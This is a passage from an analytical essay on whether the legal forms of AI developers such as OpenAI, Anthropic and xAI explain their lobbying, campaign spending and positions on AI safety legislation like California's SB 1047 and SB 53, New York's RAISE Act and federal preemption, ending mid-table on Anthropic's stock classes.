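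The legislature adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, dropping the Frontier Model Division and narrowing enforcement before harm occurs. It did not adopt others, and kept the duty on cloud providers, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain, but did not ask him to sign it. Its position was still somewhat more favourable than it had committed to in July, when it promised support only if the legislature accepted every change.

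On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, to oppose it. OpenAI said it supported the aim of safe development but wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". It asked for no specific amendments. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI also listed three bills in Congress that it supported, none of which would have put a duty on the company. It said they would back a federal safety institute, widen access to research computing and fund education.

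Anthropic agreed that the federal government might, in theory, be best placed to handle these risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. So far it has been right, since senators were still negotiating a bill two years later.

Commercial exposure doesn't easily explain why Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about the bill. According to Anthropic, both companies and Google already had safety policies similar to what the bill required. Neither company estimated the cost of compliance in its letter, but the extra paperwork would presumably have been similar. Both also had legal forms meant to restrain the profit motive. If anything, OpenAI's should have weakened it more, because a nonprofit controlled the company and investors' returns were capped. Yet OpenAI joined Google in opposing the bill. Glaeser and Shleifer's model could account for this only if OpenAI's managers felt little reluctance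 to fight the bill, or if the returns allowed under the cap were still large enough to outweigh that reluctance.

The beliefs of Anthropic's founders are a more likely explanation for its lobbying than its legal form is. The founders set up the company in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly over safety, so the differences in belief existed before Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did. Reputation may also have mattered, because a company that markets itself as careful would lose more by opposing a prominent safety bill than other developers would.

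Anthropic's record looks less favourable when the companies' trade associations are included. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Anthropic, like the other large developers, either lobbied against the bill or belonged to an organisation that did, though it cautioned that members don't necessarily share an association's views. Two days after Anthropic's letter to Newsom, a coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) said the latest amendments had failed to address most of the bill's core problems. Anthropic's dues may therefore have helped pay for a campaign against a bill it mildly favoured.

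### xAI and Elon Musk

xAI is the nearest thing among these companies to the test described earlier, in which a company changes its form but keeps its founder. Musk incorporated it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, which obliged it to have an outsider assess its social impact each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder. CNBC reported in August 2025 that Nevada records showed xAI had ended that status by May 9, 2024. Few people had noticed. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, still described xAI as a benefit corporation.

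Musk backed SB 1047 on August 26, 2024, more than three months after xAI had changed from a benefit corporation to a conventional one. In a post quoted by Fortune, Musk called it "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill, and mentioned having advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Musk's belief in safety rules seems to have continued after the legal form changed, whereas support should have faded if the form had made xAI favour such rules. This is consistent with a selection effect, in which the same conviction may have led Musk both to choose a protective form in 2023 and to support the bill in 2024.

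Compliance costs would have given xAI a reason to oppose the bill. It didn't publish even a draft safety plan until February 2025, so in August 2024 it had more work to do under the bill than Anthropic or OpenAI. But Musk also had a commercial reason to want a law that bound everyone. xAI was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which Musk had sued earlier that month, and a rule that slowed the leaders might have helped a latecomer. A social media post also takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence than a letter from the company or spending on lobbyists would have been.

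In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a law on AI systems, arguing among other things that the law compelled speech, was too vague and burdened commerce between states. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on the suit.

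xAI had the same founder and the same conventional form when Musk supported one state law and when it sued over two others. The difference probably lies in the laws. SB 1047 was about mass-casualty disasters, whereas xAI said that Colorado's law would force it to make its Grok model reflect the state's views on diversity and discrimination. Disclosing training data could also help competitors. A founder who fears catastrophe but dislikes other kinds of regulation could consistently hold all three positions.

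xAI complained that regulating AI state by state creates "a patchwork across the country" that hampers innovation, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over State's New AI Law* (2026). Musk had supported SB 1047, though the same objection would have applied to it.

### SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The six companies split differently over the later proposals.

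| Company | SB 53 | EU code | State laws and preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wanted credit for federal or EU commitments | Signed | Wants mandatory federal rules in place of a patchwork |
| Anthropic | Registered support | Signed | No preemption without a "rigorous" federal law |
| Google | Not on committee's list | Signed, with reservations | Lobbied for preemption |
| Microsoft | Not on committee's list | Signed | Its lobbyists backed a moratorium in 2025 |
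| Meta | Not on committee's list | Refused to sign | Its lobbyists backed a moratorium in 2025 |
| xAI | Not on committee's list | Signed safety chapter only | Sued over two state laws |

The SB 53 column uses a list from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) of organisations that had registered a position by September 2025. Anthropic was the only one of the six developers on the list. OpenAI did not register a position, but it wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill moved slightly towards this by allowing the state to designate federal rules that could substitute for some of its own.

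The other companies could let their trade associations argue for them. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and objected to quarterly summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. They also complained that the strictest duties applied only to companies with revenue above $500 million, although a small developer could build an equally dangerous model. Removing that threshold would have broadened the law, but also imposed costs on the smaller competitors of the associations' largest members.

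By the time the committee wrote, Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns by removing independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropping whistleblower protection for contractors. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and trivial for Google.

SB 53 also resembled what Anthropic had asked for in 2024. It set a 15-day reporting deadline, covered only employees as whistleblowers, created no new agency to set standards and let companies decide what their plans contained. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Anthropic was thus in the same position as Alder, the invented heater maker, when most of Alder's heaters already had the switch. Its support for SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence that it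 acted on principle than its cautious approval of SB 1047, which would have placed a greater burden on it.

Anthropic also argued that, without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to compete. Hart and Zingales describe a similar dilemma, in which a clean company with one dirty rival may lose the whole market. Wiener had said in hearings on SB 1047 that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. A company that expects its own commitments to come under strain has a reason to want the state to enforce them, whatever its charter contains.

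New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first, and Anthropic was less supportive of it. Co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position but worried that the definitions were too broad and the fines too heavy for smaller developers. The bill had the 72-hour reporting deadline and the protection for contractors that Anthropic had tried to remove from SB 1047. After Hochul signed the milder version, both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it and called for a federal law. The two companies thus disagreed over California's demanding bill in 2024 but largely agreed on New York's less demanding final version.

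Conventional corporations responded differently to the EU code. Google and Microsoft signed all of it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, though Google warned that the code and the AI Act could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

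Both companies with a protective legal form signed the full code, as did two of the four conventional companies. With only six companies, this difference is very weak evidence that legal form matters. Signing also added few obligations, because the AI Act binds every developer that sells in the EU and the code mainly offers a simpler way to prove compliance. Meta's refusal again fits its business, since it was still giving away models that it could not monitor after release. xAI's decision to sign only part of the code matches Musk's record of supporting rules on catastrophic risk while resisting others.

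### Federal preemption

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all complained of a "patchwork" of state rules but responded differently. xAI went to court, while OpenAI cited the patchwork in opposing SB 1047. Anthropic wrote that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but supported SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

The first big fight over preemption came in 2025, when Republicans in the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state bills in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the moratorium. The Senate removed it almost unanimously.

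President Trump then sought some of the same result by executive order. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

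The companies have focused most of their lobbying on Congress. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) names Google and the chip maker Nvidia among the companies lobbying for preemption of state laws. In June 2026, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers regarding risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

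In November Trahan proposed to make federal law a floor, so that stricter state laws would remain in force. Under this approach, a federal requirement to report incidents within ten days would override California's 15-day rule but not New York's 72-hour rule, so a developer operating in both states would still need a system fast enough for New York. If federal law replaced both state rules, ten days would be enough everywhere. A company that mainly wants to reduce its costs should therefore prefer full preemption.

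Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks, Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*. Anthropic could still accept full preemption if it liked the federal law enough, so its position can best be judged by which bills it considers rigorous. That October, a leaked AI bill from the company drew criticism and put it on the defensive, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*.

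OpenAI's position on safety rules has moved closer to Anthropic's since 2024. By September 2026 it was asking for mandatory federal rules and had asked California to toughen a state law it once fought (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief political strategist, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". The two companies now seem to differ mostly over what states may do until federal rules exist. OpenAI's for-profit company also became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in this period. That change is not an obvious cause of the shift, because the nonprofit was in control before and after it, and by 2026 OpenAI was facing much more pressure for regulation.

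A draft Senate bill would test all six companies' commitment to safety rules harder than any state law has. It would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A blocked release could cost a developer far more than SB 53's $1 million penalty. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. If the final bill keeps the power to block models, supporting that power will be stronger evidence of a developer's commitment than supporting a duty to publish documents.

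### What the companies spend on federal lobbying

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million in federal lobbying, while Meta reported about $26 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their spending quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Nvidia spent $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million. Stan's growth rates imply that Anthropic spent about $3.5 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI about $2.2 million.

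Stan reports that Anthropic spent more than twice as much on lobbying in the second quarter as it had a year earlier, and that OpenAI spent nearly twice as much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent $4.42 million that quarter.

These totals don't show which side anyone took. Anthropic outspent OpenAI by almost two-thirds in the second quarter, but it could have been pushing harder for safety rules or for something else. The subjects the two companies disclosed included cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, so much of the money may have gone on winning government contracts or protecting access to training data. Even a filing that named the FRONTIER Act would not show whether the client wanted full preemption or a floor.

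Lobbying spending also depends on a company's size and on how many issues it lobbies on. Meta's quarterly spending was three times Anthropic's, but Meta also lobbies on issues such as social media and advertising. Still, the figures show that neither a PBC charter nor a mission guardian has kept OpenAI or Anthropic from increasing their lobbying.

### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Campaign money is often easier to assign to a side than lobbying money, and there is much more of it. AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That is more than 40 times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

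Some of the money went into a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator and an author of the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him. Groups linked to Public First Action, which Anthropic helped to fund, campaigned for him. Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, wrote that spending in such races reflects the industry's political divisions.

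*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that Leading the Future wants a single national framework that would override state rules, and that it aims to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. Bores was an obvious target because he was an author of the RAISE Act, a state safety law. Money tied to two Delaware PBCs, both with missions about benefiting humanity, was therefore on opposite sides of his race. No one could have predicted from the statute that governs both companies which side either would be on.

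Each company is less directly involved than the phrase "OpenAI against Anthropic" suggests. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's. Anthropic gave company money, but Stan reports that its contribution is restricted to policy education, so it may not have paid for any advertisement that asked people to vote for Bores. Directors' duties apply directly to a company's contribution but hardly at all to how an executive spends personal money.

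Bores lost the primary in June 2026. House primary voters weigh many things besides AI, so the loss doesn't show that Leading the Future's money decided the race. His defeat could still make other state legislators more cautious about sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act, especially those who hope to run for Congress.

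## OpenAI: nonprofit control, restructuring and political spending

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since 2015, but its legal means of doing so have changed twice. The company kept its mission and several of its leaders through both changes, and it lobbied on safety rules before and after the second. Its record can therefore show whether its political conduct changed with its legal form, although other things were changing too.

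### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no stockholders to sue its directors, so Delaware's attorney general represents the people the nonprofit is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that for OpenAI, this means everyone.

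By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the most advanced AI models, and created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*. The agreement also capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

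OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return up to $1 billion. A cap that high leaves most of the profit motive intact. If a safety rule cut an investor's expected return from 20 times the investment to 15 times, the investor would lose the same amount with or without the cap.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The business would have become a public benefit corporation (PBC), while the nonprofit ran charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI still defended its wider plans, and in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) it told California's attorney general that one petition contained "serious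 misconceptions".

The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.

| | 2015–2019 | 2019–October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the business | Nonprofit | Capped-profit subsidiary | PBC |
| Who is in charge | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board | PBC's board, which the Foundation appoints |
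| Mission against profit | No investors | Mission first | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Investors' returns | None | Capped | Uncapped |

The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them at any time. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which former OpenAI employee Page Hedley wrote with three legal and policy advocates.

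That power would be hard to use against the Foundation's wishes. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If each share carries one vote, removing a director the Foundation supported would have required about 90 percent of the other votes, and therefore Microsoft's support. Later share issues may have changed these figures.

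A bigger limit on the Foundation's control is that its board and the PBC's have nearly the same members. At the start, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also served on the PBC's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious directors can keep the two sets of duties apart. If the PBC's board approved a campaign against a safety bill, nearly the same people would decide, as Foundation directors, whether to overrule it.

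The Foundation has since added a director who is not on the PBC's board, Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has also joined its safety committee and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer.

The Foundation also has more money at stake than it used to. Its 26 percent of the company was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At that valuation, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 1 percent would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion. Its directors could decide that the mission was worth the loss, but they are not financially indifferent to such a rule, and may never have been.

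### What the attorneys general required

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. Neither the agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) nor Delaware's summary of its own terms mentions lobbying, campaign donations or legislation. Some of the commitments could still affect lobbying indirectly.

| Commitment | Could it reach lobbying? |
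|---|---|
| The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues | Possibly, if a position on a safety bill counts as such an issue |
| The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards or halt the release of a model | Probably not, because its remit is developing and releasing models |
| The Foundation must approve a change of mission, a sale of the business or most new voting shares | No |
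| The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Only if OpenAI chooses to include it |
| Senior executives are available to meet California's attorney general's office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year | Yes, as a subject of discussion |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or a move out of the state | No |

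The safety committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board. But nothing in the agreement clearly requires the committee to see a letter asking a governor to veto a bill, because such a letter does not involve releasing a model.

The duty to consider only the mission is more promising. It applies to "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", including but not limited to the committee's decisions. A court could read that phrase to cover the company's position on a law about the safety of its models. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might conflict with the mission.

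Even on the broader reading, the duty would restrict the directors' reasons more than their positions. Suppose a bill requiring outside audits would cost OpenAI $50 million a year. The directors could not oppose it to save the money, but could oppose it because they thought a federal law would protect people better. OpenAI gave that reason for opposing California's SB 1047 in 2024. It would be hard to prove in court that the directors did not believe it.

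Enforcement is stronger than in an ordinary PBC, where only stockholders can sue over the balancing duty. The attorneys general can act against the Foundation's directors if they neglect the mission, for instance by keeping PBC directors who undermine it. But using that power against lobbying would be difficult because the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. A state official who punished a company for opposing a state bill would face an obvious constitutional challenge.

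The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, and use it in carrying out the mission. The Charter comes closest to mentioning lobbying where it says that OpenAI must build advanced AI itself because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This implies that the company will do some safety advocacy, but doesn't require any or rule out lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain says that the Charter's promises are not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which limits their legal force.

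### The EU AI Act

OpenAI's first major lobbying effort on a safety law came while it had a capped-profit structure, which was supposed to put its mission ahead of profit. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could put it to high-risk uses. Under the Act, developers of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements including risk management, documentation and human oversight.

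The European Parliament's version of the Act, approved that June, did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. OpenAI was one of several companies that wanted this, so it is hard to say how much difference its paper made.

In May 2023 Altman publicly asked for regulation, telling a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. Later that month he said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said it had no plans to leave.

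OpenAI's argument to the EU had some merit, because the danger of a general-purpose model depends partly on how it is used. Google and Microsoft, both conventional corporations, had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on the companies that put AI to high-risk uses. Such a rule would move costs from model developers to their customers, and it appealed to developers regardless of their legal form.

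### The 2023 board crisis

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its strongest power by dismissing Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director, led the effort. Fried and Reiter believe that the directors acted at least partly because they thought the safety mission required it. Helen Toner, another director who voted for the dismissal, denied that they had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, according to Fortune (2023).

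More than 730 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reversed its dismissal of Altman, Allwork.Space (2023) reported, and he was back within five days. Only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him kept a seat. The nonprofit's legal powers had not changed, but the episode showed that the board could lose the company by using them against the wishes of its staff and main investor.

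Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a campaign group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 was arguably such an attempt, but its failure supports Weissman's conclusion.

There is no sign that lobbying contributed to the crisis. A board that could not keep its chief executive dismissed might find it easier to overrule him on a bill, since hundreds of employees would be unlikely to resign over a letter to a legislator. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 nine months after the crisis, so the new directors apparently either did not try to overrule him or did not succeed.

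### Preemption and the subpoenas

OpenAI was most aggressive politically in 2025, in the last months of its capped-profit structure. It asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and asked California for an easier way to comply with SB 53. At the time, OpenAI still had a duty to put its mission first, and the nonprofit's board still had authority over the whole business.

That summer and autumn OpenAI also sent subpoenas to its critics. Musk was suing the company over its turn towards profit, and OpenAI's lawyers used the case to demand documents from at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a subpoena that asked for, among other things, his private messages with California legislators. The legislature was still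 considering SB 53 at the time.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. Encode denied that Musk funded it. The brief gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about funding, but a much weaker reason to ask about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

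The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit, so they were not lobbying in the usual sense. But they could have discouraged small organisations from lobbying for safety rules, because answering a subpoena takes time and lawyers. OpenAI sent them while two attorneys general were reviewing its restructuring, when it had a strong reason to look faithful to its mission. Calvin and a lawyer from another subpoenaed group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, later helped write the Not For Private Gain statement on the outcome.

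### Policy positions since the restructuring

OpenAI has supported more safety legislation since it became a PBC. It welcomed New York's RAISE Act and endorsed an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of AI developers. Even Calvin said he was pleasantly surprised by the Illinois endorsement, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026). The company now accepts a costly audit requirement, although it fought SB 1047, which also contained one, two years earlier.

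In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that they cover independent risk assessors, standards for AI auditors, companion chatbots used by children, and screening by companies that make synthetic genes. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them.

OpenAI probably gave up less with these endorsements than with the one in Illinois. The gene-screening bill imposes duties on other companies, and the two bills on assessors and auditors mainly regulate the people who check AI developers. The chatbot bill would clearly bind OpenAI, but the company had already built parental controls and stricter settings for teenagers. The legislature had already passed all four bills when OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsements could affect only the governor's decision.

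Lehane also lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. While the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI registered no position on it and asked that other commitments count as compliance. Its support seems to have become clearer after the bill became law.

OpenAI's lobbying shifted after its legal form changed, but the new form is a poor explanation for the shift. The restructuring loosened the mission's legal hold on the company by allowing it to consider profit in decisions outside safety and security. It also removed the cap on investors' returns. If legal form were driving OpenAI's lobbying, these changes should have made the company less willing to accept costly rules.

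The attorneys general's new oversight might have had the opposite effect, though there is no evidence that they raised legislation at their meetings. Lehane instead attributes the new endorsements to a recent jump in what AI models can do. Politico describes a more commercial reason, that OpenAI turned to campaigning state by state because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. If Congress will not override state laws, the next best result for a large developer is for states to pass laws similar to one another, and supporting those laws gives OpenAI some influence over what they contain.

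### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

The largest political donation associated with OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, rather than from the company. They were among the first big backers of Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against Alex Bores. It was formed in 2025. It also opposes candidates who want a halt to new data centres, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The super PAC said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave another $50 million.

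The Brockmans paid the first $25 million. In February 2026 the super PAC told the New York Times that the rest would arrive by the end of March, but it did not come then or in the following three months (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Meanwhile, staff criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Brockman himself told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways the super PAC had used its money.

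On June 1 OpenAI tried to distance itself from the super PAC Leading the Future. It said it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, and had no employee-funded PAC. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and adds that the company neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations". The statement does not cover trade associations or 501(c)(4) groups, the nonprofits that can lobby without limit, although OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* has sections on both.

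Ten days later Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly. The New York Times reported it on September 30, so he had changed his position by June, though the reversal seemed to come in the autumn.

Some employees had donated as well as complained. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the biggest political donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. Stan reports that after Bores lost, some employees announced in July that they would jointly give over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a competing super PAC.

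The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for Brockman's decision, while *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees. The Alliance has an interest in its account because it makes opposition look effective. But Brockman's own message also supports that account, since he mentions the distraction to people at the company. His doubts about the group's spending may also have mattered. He had already missed the first payment date when he voiced them, and it is unclear whether he had decided by then.

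There is no public sign that the Foundation's board played any part in Brockman's donation. The powers that the attorneys general had negotiated for the board did not cover it, and a formal ban might have been illegal because California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities. The directors could still have asked Brockman privately to stop, and outsiders would not necessarily know.

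If staff did persuade Brockman, they constrained this donation more than the company's legal form did. The $25 million he withheld is 125 times the $200,000 his employees planned to give to the other side. The employees had reason to stay quiet, since many own OpenAI stock that a costly law could make less valuable.

Employees' influence does not always favour safety. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used the threat of disruption to defeat the directors responsible for the mission. Employees can also leave, and those who care most about safety may go first. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in 2024 and said safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune. A company that keeps losing such people will face less resistance from those who remain.

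Staff could also object to Leading the Future because they knew about it. Super PACs must disclose their donors, and Brockman's name was in the news for months. Employees would find it much harder to organise against a quiet request to a senator's office or a position taken by a trade association.

### Safeguards for the wrong events

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a broader case against relying on OpenAI's structure in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. He accepts that the structure creates real friction, but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for for-profit businesses that add a public purpose. OpenAI started with a public purpose and used the form to make room for profit, so he thinks three parts of the law now work backwards.

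Public benefit corporation (PBC) law protects directors who depart from the company's original aim. In an ordinary PBC, this protects a board that gives up some profit for the public good, but because OpenAI's original aim was its mission, there it protects a board that gives up some of the mission for profit. The rule that lets companies excuse directors from paying damages then covers the decisions that most need checking. A court also has no standard for judging whether the directors fairly balanced profit, now a legitimate aim, against a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

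The inversion could change how the board justifies lobbying against a costly safety rule. Under the 2019 agreement, the board had to justify its opposition by the mission. Now it can openly consider the cost to stockholders if lobbying falls outside the safety and security duty. If lobbying falls within that duty, the board may still consider only the mission, and the inversion doesn't apply. Muchin Goldblatt's argument is therefore strongest on questions that the attorneys general's agreements leave most unclear, such as whether the duty covers lobbying.

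He also names dangers that even a stricter PBC law would miss. One is steady commercial pressure that never triggers a formal check. Most lobbying fits this description, because a company can soften a bill one clause at a time without releasing a dangerous model or changing its mission. Another is an executive acting alone. Brockman's donation comes close, though he was spending his own money. A third is pressure from the government. Muchin Goldblatt compares how OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands from the US Department of Defense in February 2026, and attributes the difference to their leaders' convictions rather than to corporate form. This is a single comparison, and the donation suggests that employees' convictions can matter too.

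OpenAI defends its structure mainly by arguing that the mission and the business support each other. Taylor (2025), the board chair, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation's stake will grow as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation will spend the money on its mission, starting with $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. He calls the arrangement the strongest form of mission-focused governance in the industry. His argument is a good answer to the charge that the nonprofit gave up its assets for too little, but a weaker one to concerns about lobbying, because the stake gives the Foundation a charitable reason to want OpenAI's profits protected from regulation.

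OpenAI asks people to judge it on policy by what it says and does in public, and promises to argue in its own name. Lehane says the company wants mandatory federal rules for the few laboratories that build the most capable models, including OpenAI. He says it would slow or stop development that it could not make safe, and that it will support serious bills even when it would have designed them differently.

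The draft Senate bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models would test that promise. OpenAI already lets its own safety committee halt a release, and presents that power as proof of its commitment to the mission. If it lobbied against giving the government a similar power, it would have to explain why the government is less fit to use it than a committee of the Foundation's board, because it could not easily argue that the power itself is harmful.

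## Anthropic: a benefit trust, founder control and a stock market listing

OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of the company it controls, but much of its wealth depends on that company's success. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects only four of seven directors, and its trustees have no financial stake. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the remaining power because they secured a majority of ordinary stockholder votes just before the company listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The trust and the founders have not publicly disagreed about politics, so it is hard to tell whose influence the company's lobbying reflects.

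### Five classes of stock

The prospectus for the listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of common stock. Only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and co-founders | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires them | Yes |
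| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
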